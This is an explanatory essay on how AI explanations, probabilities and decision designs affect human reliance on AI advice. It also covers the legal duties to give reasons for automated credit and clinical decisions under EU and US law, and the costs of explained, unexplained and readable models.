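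When users cannot verify every piece of advice, probabilities can help them choose which pieces to check. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives its diagnosis a 95% chance of being correct for each of 80 patients and a 55% chance for each of another 20. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the tool makes about four mistakes in the first group and nine in the second. A doctor who re-examines only the second group will review about nine of the 13 mistakes.

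The loan officer's 23% is a different kind of number, the risk of default. A bank might decline applicants with a risk of 20% or more because defaults are expensive, even though 77 out of 100 applicants with a 23% risk would repay. The officer can still see that this application is close to the cut-off and that one with a 60% risk is not.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compares probabilities with other displays. In one experiment, 100 university students in five groups of 20 each solved ten hard puzzles, choosing the missing piece of a pattern of shapes from eight options. One group had no help, and another saw only an AI's answer. The other three groups saw the answer with one addition: a written explanation, a heatmap of the areas that most affected the answer, or a probability for each option. The researchers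 chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

Students without help got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four groups with AI answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences in accuracy among those four. The 20 students who saw probabilities chose the correct option in 30 of the 80 cases where the AI was wrong (37.5%), while the 20 who saw written explanations did so in 13 of 80 (16.2%). The differences between the four groups on this measure were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). They may not be due to how the answers were presented, because the written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group.

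Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. There were again 20 students in each group, and the AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
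| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations clearly led to the highest accuracy. The paper also reports significant differences in recovery, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The probabilities did not help, perhaps because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A bank that wants to show probabilities therefore has to check their calibration first.

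The two experiments fit the idea that ease of checking matters. A student can compare a written argument directly with a written logic question, but has to translate a verbal account of a picture puzzle back into shapes, as with the written directions for a maze. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, which may have made them easier to compare. The experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

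### Asking the user to decide first

People who see the advice first may start from it and look for reasons to agree, while people who have already decided can compare it with their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

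Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to make a first choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions", because they are meant to make people think before they accept the advice. The table gives the share of meals for which people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
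|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have used the right suggestions less. The averages imply that they identified the ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI did much better than either group.

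Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs for their main comparison: deciding first, waiting, and clicking a button. They found no significant differences between the three. Adding a message about the AI's confidence to the explanation also made no significant difference.

People found the forcing designs more complex, but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or preference. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, the designs significantly increased how often these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

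Answering before seeing the advice can also make people cling to their own answer. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time if they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time if they were most confident. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right. A confident loan officer may likewise reject good advice as well as bad.

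### Giving evidence without a recommendation

A designer can also leave out the recommendation instead of delaying it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user considers possible answers and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. He contrasts this with the usual approach of recommending an answer and then defending it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind that shows evidence for and against several diagnoses of a photographed skin lesion.

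One way to calculate such evidence is called weight of evidence. For the possibility that an applicant will default, the weight of a fact is

weight = log₂ [ P(fact, if the person defaults) / P(fact, if the person repays) ]

Suppose 40% of defaulters had two late payments in the past year, but only 10% of those who repaid did. The ratio is 4, so the late payments have a weight of +2. If 30% of defaulters and 60% of those who repaid earn as much as this applicant, her salary has a weight of −1. The officer sees evidence for default and weaker evidence against it, and has to judge how they apply to her.

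An officer who adds the two weights gets +1, so the applicant's odds of default are twice the average. If the average risk is 12%, the applicant's is about 21%, assuming that salary and late payments are unrelated among defaulters and among people who repay. An officer who isn't given a recommendation can therefore still work one out, but doing so takes some thought.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach experimentally in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw weights of evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the tool than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They under-relied on it slightly more than the group that received recommendations.

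The main drawback of evaluative AI is the effort it takes to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests evaluative AI for important decisions by experts who have time to explore the options. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be better for making decisions on a large scale. For example, a doctor with a puzzling patient may want to read the evidence for three diagnoses, but a caseworker with forty routine files may not have time to do the same.

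### Telling users how past decisions turned out

All the designs so far depend on the user having some idea of when the tool is likely to be wrong. Users can learn this if they find out what happened after each decision. A loan officer who repeatedly sees the tool rate applicants as risky because they applied at night, and then sees them repay, can start to discount that reason. Without the explanation, the officer might notice the errors but not what they had in common.

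Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 earlier studies. They compared the performance of people working with an AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only ten of the studies gave any participants feedback on outcomes. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session with no practice, so they had little chance to learn.

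| Explained advice | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 standard deviations | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 standard deviations | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that explanations help people using an AI do better than either would alone only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for other study features. Marusich and colleagues gave people feedback after every decision and still found no clear benefit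 from written rationales.

Loan outcomes arrive too late, if at all, for a bank to give such feedback during normal work. The bank could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time, officers would have to judge about 200 loans to see 30 of its errors.

### Combining independent judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied the remaining alternative, in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides between them. Neither person has to judge the AI's advice.

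If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

*h*·*a* + *h*·(1 − *a*)·*h* + (1 − *h*)·*a*·*h*

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses correctly. If officers are right 80% of the time and the tool 85%, the rule is right about 91% of the time. If officers are right only 70% of the time, the rule is right just under 85% of the time, and the bank would do slightly better following the tool alone. Real errors are often not independent, because people and models find some of the same cases hard.

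The researchers simulated this rule using ten existing datasets, so nobody in the study worked under it. They paired up people who had judged the same cases without help and calculated what the rule would have decided. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

They traced the gain to the cases where the AI disagreed with the first person. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to it 34% of the time, whereas the second person chose the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's answer in 47% of those cases, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. But the AI was right more often, and in 1,000 cases these rates imply about 78 more correct decisions where it was right and 43 fewer where it was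 wrong.

Four of the datasets also included people who received explanations, which allowed 16 further comparisons. The rule was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. But in three of those 11 comparisons, people saw explanations without the AI's prediction, so they never received its advice. In the other eight, the 95% interval excluded zero only for the dermatologists distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. In that dataset, the rule was 3 points more accurate than explained advice, with an interval from about 0.5 to 4.7, and explained advice was no better than unexplained advice.

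All three losses came from the task of detecting fake hotel reviews. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, little better than chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time. People and the AI disagreed about nearly half the reviews, and the second person was also almost guessing. With those accuracies, the formula gives the rule an accuracy of only about 70%. People who saw the AI's prediction and its accuracy could follow the prediction, and they beat the rule by 6 points. They would have done even better by following every prediction. Using advice well requires knowing when to follow it, whereas the rule requires people to be good at the task itself.

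The rule also takes more work, because a second person has to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For the dermatologists, the share was 33%, or about 11 second opinions for each additional correct diagnosis. Some of the gain may come from this extra person, since the people who received advice had nobody to consult. For people of middling ability, the rule was 9.7 points more accurate than receiving advice when the second person was among the best performers, but 3.3 points less accurate when that person was among the worst. A bank could therefore let junior officers judge every application and send only the disagreements to senior ones.

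Another rule uses the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need a second person. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and 60% for the AI. The calculation reused the answers of those 20 students, who had already seen the AI's advice, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work with independent judgments.

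## Giving reasons to the people affected and meeting legal duties

A loan officer uses an explanation to make a decision, but the applicant receives one afterwards, so her explanation can improve the decision only if she disputes it. The bank may still owe her reasons, even if its own tests show that explanations don't make its officers more accurate. The practical argument for giving reasons is that she knows her own affairs and can spot a false record that nobody at the bank would question. The moral argument is that an institution making a serious decision about someone should treat her as a person who can understand the reasons and answer them, even when the decision is right. Unlike the practical argument, this one doesn't depend on reasons leading to corrections.

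### Understanding, contesting and changing the result

The applicant with a missed payment and high debt has a predicted risk of 40%, above the bank's limit of 20%. If she wants to understand the refusal, the bank can explain it in a few plain sentences. It should tell her which facts counted, what the limit was, and whether an officer made the decision or merely passed on the model's result.

To contest the refusal, she needs more information, and how much depends on what went wrong. She can show that the missed payment was the bank's mistake only if she sees the record. She can object to the use of her postcode only if she knows the model uses it, so she needs to be told even if it added just half a point to her risk. If her employer is about to pay off the debt, she has to know what the bank inferred from the debt. She also needs access to someone who can reverse the decision, which an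 explanation doesn't provide.

If she only wants the loan, she needs to know of a change she can make that the bank will accept. "Without the debt, we would approve you" gives her one. But it leaves out the missed payment, so she might spend a year paying off her debt when a phone call about the bank's mistake would have been enough.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that affected people want to know why an outcome is justified as well as how the system produced it, partly because they see the system as carrying out the intentions and values of the institution behind it. An applicant who learns that her missed payment added 20 points may reply that one missed payment is no reason to turn anybody down. To answer her, the bank has to defend its lending policy, and the attribution doesn't help it do that.

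### A refused phone contract

In the European Union, the main right to reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

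A bank takes a legal risk if it relies on an officer's sign-off to avoid these rules, which cover solely automated decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same reasoning may apply to a bank whose officers almost always follow the score.

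*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a CJEU judgment of 27 February 2025, settled what counts as meaningful information, which the SCHUFA ruling had left open. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company sued, claiming that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

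The company had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting" in her score. The score showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The company told her nothing more after losing in court, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that the company had done enough. When she challenged the city's decision, Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the same formula, covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the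 company had to disclose under EU law.

### What the company has to tell her

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives her a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company cannot refuse to explain just because its calculation is complex. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

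For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation or something close to one. The Court left that decision to the Vienna court, so a counterfactual may not always be enough.

The word "actually" seems to make an explanation's fidelity to the model a legal requirement as well as a technical one. A believable account of her finances would not be enough if the company had calculated something else. The Court held that the company must explain any difference between its real assessment and the equally weighted one it had described to her.

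A bank that uses the points card from the first example could probably meet this standard by sending the applicant the card with her points filled in. The card is short, and it is the procedure the bank applied. A bank with a complex model has to find a summary that is both simple and true.

If the company thinks that the answer contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because it decides every case in advance. The authority or court may withhold part of the answer from her, but the CJEU repeats the GDPR's statement that she should not be refused information altogether.

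This procedure also offers a way to check complex models. An applicant cannot rerun the bank's model, but an authority with access to it could do so and test whether the explanation is true. The authority might not find the time to do that for a case as small as a €10 phone contract.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that credit assessment is on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.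 She can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

Explaining the model is not enough to meet this duty. If the officer refused the loan partly because of something the applicant mentioned in the interview, that is a main element of the decision, but it won't appear in a SHAP chart. The bank also has to record the officer's reasons.

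Patients get less from Article 86, because it doesn't cover diagnostic tools that are high-risk only under Annex I of the Act. Annex I is a separate list of product-safety laws, including those on medical devices.

It is hard to establish when the right begins. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left that date unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The Omnibus did postpone Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which classify systems as high-risk and set the duties for them. For Annex III systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which grants the right and is in Chapter IX.

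But an applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a credit model high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, if an organisation's high-risk system was in service before that date, the Act applies to the organisation only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Every credit model in use today was in service before December 2027, so on a literal reading, a refused borrower cannot use Article 86 before then, and may never be able to if the bank leaves an old model unchanged. A court might reach a different conclusion, since Article 86 identifies its systems by pointing to Annex III, and the postponement does not cover the annex.

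An applicant who tried to use the right now might not know that the bank had used such a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a grace period for the duty to inform people under Article 26(11).

The level of detail that Article 86 requires in an explanation is also uncertain. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act, which would bring in the Dun & Bradstreet standard. It also asks the EU for guidelines that make explanations "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms".

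### American rules on credit and clinical software

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, and it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a late-night application was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose that, even if it seems odd.

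The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In Merrick and Taly's Lending Club example, a similar choice of comparison group changed how much of the prediction was attributed to the applicant's income and credit score. A lender that follows the commentary therefore still has some control over which reasons the applicant sees.

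These notices are more useful to an applicant for contesting a decision than for learning how to get a better one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying whether she needs another month in the job or another five years.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how they apply to complex algorithms. The circulars only interpret the rules. The Act and Regulation B themselves require a lender that uses a complex model to give specific reasons, whatever the status of the circulars.

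The comparable American rule for clinical software concerns the doctor and gives the patient no right to an explanation. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must enable health professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on applying this condition is not binding, but the condition itself is in the Act. A developer whose tool fails the condition can still seek to market it as a regulated device. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so adding a saliency map to an X-ray tool would not free its developer from regulation.

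### Whether post-hoc explanations can meet these duties

The CJEU mentioned something like a counterfactual, but a true counterfactual can still be useless to the applicant. If she did miss a payment, the bank that tells her "without the missed payment, we would approve you" is describing a change she cannot make. But if the bank leaves such changes out, she may never learn that the missed payment counted, and if the record is wrong, that is the one fact she could have disputed. The bank can avoid this by sending her one counterfactual about the missed payment and another about something she can change.

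A counterfactual also reveals only the inputs that it changes. Suppose the model adds 3 points to the risk of everyone in her postcode. An explanation that mentions only her debt would be accurate, but it would give her no reason to suspect that her address counted against her. To find that out, she needs the list of all the data that the bank used, not just a few counterfactuals. None of these rules obliges the bank to lend to her once she has made the change.

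Attributions come closer to the American list of principal reasons, but some attributions include factors that the lender did not score. Conditional filling-in, for example, gives the late fee a share even though the model does not use it. A lender that reported the fee as a principal reason would be giving a false reason. A written rationale can also give a false reason if it cites something that the model has no data on.

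Even a perfectly faithful attribution does not show that the decision was correct. If the bank's records wrongly show a missed payment, the model will use it, and the attribution will correctly give it 20 points. A model that unfairly marks down everyone from one part of town will also produce faithful attributions. To judge whether the refusal was right, somebody has to check the record against the facts and the lending rule against what borrowers later did.

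A bank with a complex model could still write an adequate letter. It would list the data the model used, the main reasons, and at least one change the applicant could make, which the bank had tested on the model. It would also state what the officer contributed and whom to contact for a review. Software can draft the reasons and the suggested change, but the bank has to take the rest from its records and procedures.

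### Trust and appeals

Giving reasons also affects what people do about a decision. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

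Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. People's intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. These are large changes, although people who received explanations were still slightly more inclined to appeal than not.

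The researchers take this as evidence that explanations make the process feel fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. On this reading, people who understand a ruling and feel taken seriously by the court have less need to fight it, and courts hear fewer hopeless appeals. That would support the moral argument for giving reasons, since people seem to value the respect even when they lose.

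The same figures could also mean that explanations make people accept decisions they ought to challenge. A courteous explanation can show respect even if it is false, or if it is true but the court's decision is bad. The press release doesn't give separate results for correct and incorrect rulings, so readers can't tell whether the appeals people didn't file would have failed.

Suppose that a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and that half of each group would appeal without an explanation. Two quite different explanations could reduce the total number of appeals equally:

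| Explanation | Appeals from 100 wrongly refused | Appeals from 900 rightly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Only reassures | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Helps people spot errors | 76 | 324 | 400 |

If every justified appeal succeeds, the reassuring explanation leaves 10 more people wrongly refused than no explanation would, and the informative one leaves 26 fewer. A manager who looked only at the number of appeals would think the two explanations worked equally well.

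People may also respond differently to a real loss than to an imagined ruling, because a real appeal takes money and months. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice had affected the people whose cases went through them, because evaluations had looked at the staff who operate the tools. A bank could learn more by checking a random sample of its own refusals for factual errors, including refusals that nobody challenged, and seeing whether applicants with errors in their files had appealed more often than the others.

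## Adding up the costs and choosing a tool

A bank that owes refused applicants true reasons must pay to produce and check them, even if its loan officers never see them. Showing explanations to officers adds further costs, some of which fall on people outside the bank. A readable model avoids several of these costs but may predict less well.

| Cost | Where it arises | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
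| Less accurate predictions | Readable model, if it is worse | The bank and wrongly refused applicants, or patients |
| Reading time | Readable model and explained tool | Staff, and people waiting for a decision |
| Computing, testing and upkeep | Mostly the explained tool | The bank |
| Copying of the model | Any tool that gives reasons to outsiders | The model's owner |
| Leaks of personal data | Mostly the explained tool | People whose records trained the model |
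| Gaming | Any tool that gives reasons to applicants | The bank and honest borrowers |

### What a simpler model loses

On loan records, a good readable model often predicts nearly as well as a complex one. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a readable model loses on photographs of the retina in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*. Their network checks for an eye disease caused by diabetes by scoring small overlapping patches of the photograph for signs of the disease and averaging the scores. A doctor can see how much each patch counted, but not how the network computed that patch's score.

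This readable network classified 90.6% of 6,956 test photographs correctly, and an ordinary network classified 91.4% correctly. Each was more accurate on five of ten datasets from other sources. The readable network missed about 100 more of the 1,838 test photographs that showed disease, but raised about 50 fewer false alarms. A hospital could catch more disease by lowering the cut-off, but would get more false alarms.

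### Reading time

Most measured reading times are well under a minute. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the important facts added roughly 4 seconds per case, while a bar chart added 9 and a text added 12. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thinking aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and over 30 seconds on the slowest of three formats. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the stage of pregnancy from scans in 17.2 seconds without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

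*Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small devices, found that structured explanations delayed people less than unstructured ones. Marusich and colleagues found that extremely persuasive rationales slowed people down even though the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

An explanation can also save time by showing people where to look. In Djoumessi and colleagues' study, six eye specialists took 15.9 seconds per photograph with the prediction alone and 11.7 seconds when the tool also drew boxes around suspicious patches. Their accuracy was 61.1% without the tool, 75.8% with the prediction alone and 78.6% with the prediction and boxes. Three of the six co-wrote the study, so a larger test with outside doctors would be more convincing.

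### Computing and upkeep

SHAP explanations take little computation for boosted trees, which have a fast exact method, but they can take a lot if the predictions come from a language model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculates that explaining one loan case with 21 inputs takes about 440 calls to the language model. Explaining 10,000 applications would take about 4.4 million calls, compared with 10,000 for the predictions.

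*Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME as impractical for language models beyond a handful of cases. Gradient methods are faster, but they need the model's weights, which most commercial suppliers don't release. In *PLEX* (2025), SHAP and LIME took 5.67 seconds to explain a short text, and a new method took 0.52 seconds. Both papers promote a faster method, so their criticisms of SHAP and LIME warrant some caution. At 5.67 seconds each, 10,000 explanations would take about 16 hours, and a bank could run them overnight in batches.

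Staff time may well cost more than computing. Whenever the bank retrains its model, the developers have to check again that the explanations accurately describe it, and someone has to check that the letters to applicants still match. The retina network produces its explanations without a second system, but the hospital still has to validate the network.

### Copying, leaks and gaming

An attacker who collects enough explanations can build a copy of the model. Counterfactuals are especially useful because they show where approval turns into refusal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a copy that agreed with the original model in about 93% of cases after only 1,000 queries, even though the attacker knew little about the data. Copying was easier when the attacker received several different counterfactuals for each case. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that attackers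 can use the best possible counterfactuals to extract decision trees and combinations of trees efficiently. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies copying on tabular data, reports that feature attributions can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

An applicant can't copy the bank's model from one refusal letter. Someone could copy it using a website that lets anyone enter invented applicants and read the reasons, but the bank can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries. If the bank publishes a points card, anyone can copy the card directly.

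Explanations can also reveal whose records trained the model, as *Explanations Leak* (2026) demonstrates with counterfactuals. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. The paper also finds that training methods designed to protect privacy do not necessarily make the explanations worse. Copying a model can also leak personal data, because an attacker can search the copy for it, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

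Gaming means changing an input without changing the risk. The points card adds 2 points for debts above 40% of income. An applicant at 41% who reads the card can move a small debt into her brother's name for a week and avoid the 2 points, though she is still as likely to default. If she pays off a large debt instead, the bank has no reason to object. Gaming is therefore a bigger problem for inputs that are easy to change and only loosely connected to repayment, such as the hour of application. The bank can leave those out of the model, which is better than hiding them.

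### An invented comparison of three tools

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 small-loan decisions a year, and each wrong decision costs it $200. All the figures in this example are invented. The earlier accuracy formula gives the number of errors.

| | Readable model | Complex model, prediction only | Complex model, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Right advice followed | 90% | 90% | 95% |
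| Wrong advice corrected | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Errors | 1,680 | 1,750 | 1,550 |
| Cost of errors | $336,000 | $350,000 | $310,000 |
| Cost of explanations | – | – | $25,000 |
| Total | $336,000 | $350,000 | $335,000 |

Reading the explanation takes 30 seconds per case, which comes to $5,000 a year if an officer's time costs $60 an hour. Upkeep costs another $20,000, about two months of one person's work at the same rate. The explained tool comes out $15,000 ahead of the unexplained one but only $1,000 ahead of the readable model. To pay for itself, the explanation has to prevent 125 errors, or 1.25 per 100 decisions.

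A lead of $1,000 is too small to base a choice on. The next table changes the assumptions and gives the totals in thousands of dollars:

| Assumption changed | Readable | Prediction only | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 350 | 335 |
| Officers take 30 seconds to read the readable model | 341 | 350 | 335 |
| Officers correct only 40% of the readable model's errors | 370 | 350 | 335 |
| Explanation prevents 100 errors instead of 200 | 336 | 350 | 355 |
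| Both of the previous two changes | 370 | 350 | 355 |
| The bank must produce explanations for applicants anyway | 336 | 370 | 335 |
| Each error costs $2,000 | 3,360 | 3,500 | 3,125 |

The result depends mostly on how many of the model's errors the officers correct. The readable model does well only because the example assumes that they correct half of them. If they correct 40%, as they do with the unexplained complex model, the readable model becomes the most expensive of the three. Few experiments have tested whether people correct readable models more often, so the bank has to measure this itself.

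The assumption that the explanation prevents 200 errors is also optimistic, because the average benefit found in experiments corresponds to only about 100. At $200 per error, preventing 100 errors would save about $20,000, less than the $25,000 cost. The savings would exceed the cost if each error cost more than $250.

Reading time matters much less, since it would have to reach two minutes per case before the explained tool lost its advantage over the unexplained one. The number of decisions matters more because upkeep costs about the same for a small lender as for a large one. Under the original assumptions, the explanation saves more than it costs only above about 5,700 decisions a year.

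If the bank is required to give applicants reasons, it has to pay the $20,000 anyway. Showing the same explanations to officers then adds only the $5,000 in reading time, and preventing 25 errors is enough to justify that cost. Even the average benefit from the experiments would justify it.

Having officers accept every recommendation from the complex model would be cheaper than all three options. They would make 1,500 errors, costing $300,000, and would save time. A bank that keeps officers in charge therefore needs another reason, such as a legal duty to offer human review, unusual cases that the model handles badly, or errors that cost far more than the average.

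### Whether testing can replace explanation

Some researchers would spend the money on testing instead. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere.

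Supporters of this view often compare prediction tools with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify using them. Treatments based on convincing theories, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its reasoning looks sensible, some patients may go undiagnosed.

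*Beware explanations from AI in health care* objects specifically to making explanations compulsory. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared use black-box models, so such a rule would in practice require post-hoc explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the argument that health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it. Mingels (2026) similarly found, in interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, that the clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in how to act on the tool's output.

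The main objection to relying on testing is that a test covers only the cases someone tried. If a tool makes no mistakes on 30 patients with a rare condition, its true error rate for such patients could still be almost 10%. The COVID-19 networks are evidence for both sides, because testing them on images from elsewhere revealed their failure but could have missed one of their shortcuts.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug trial follows patients who take the drug, whereas most tools have been tested only on old records or in artificial settings. Only two of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. A drug's composition also stays the same, but a bank retrains its model and its applicants change. The bank also cannot check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

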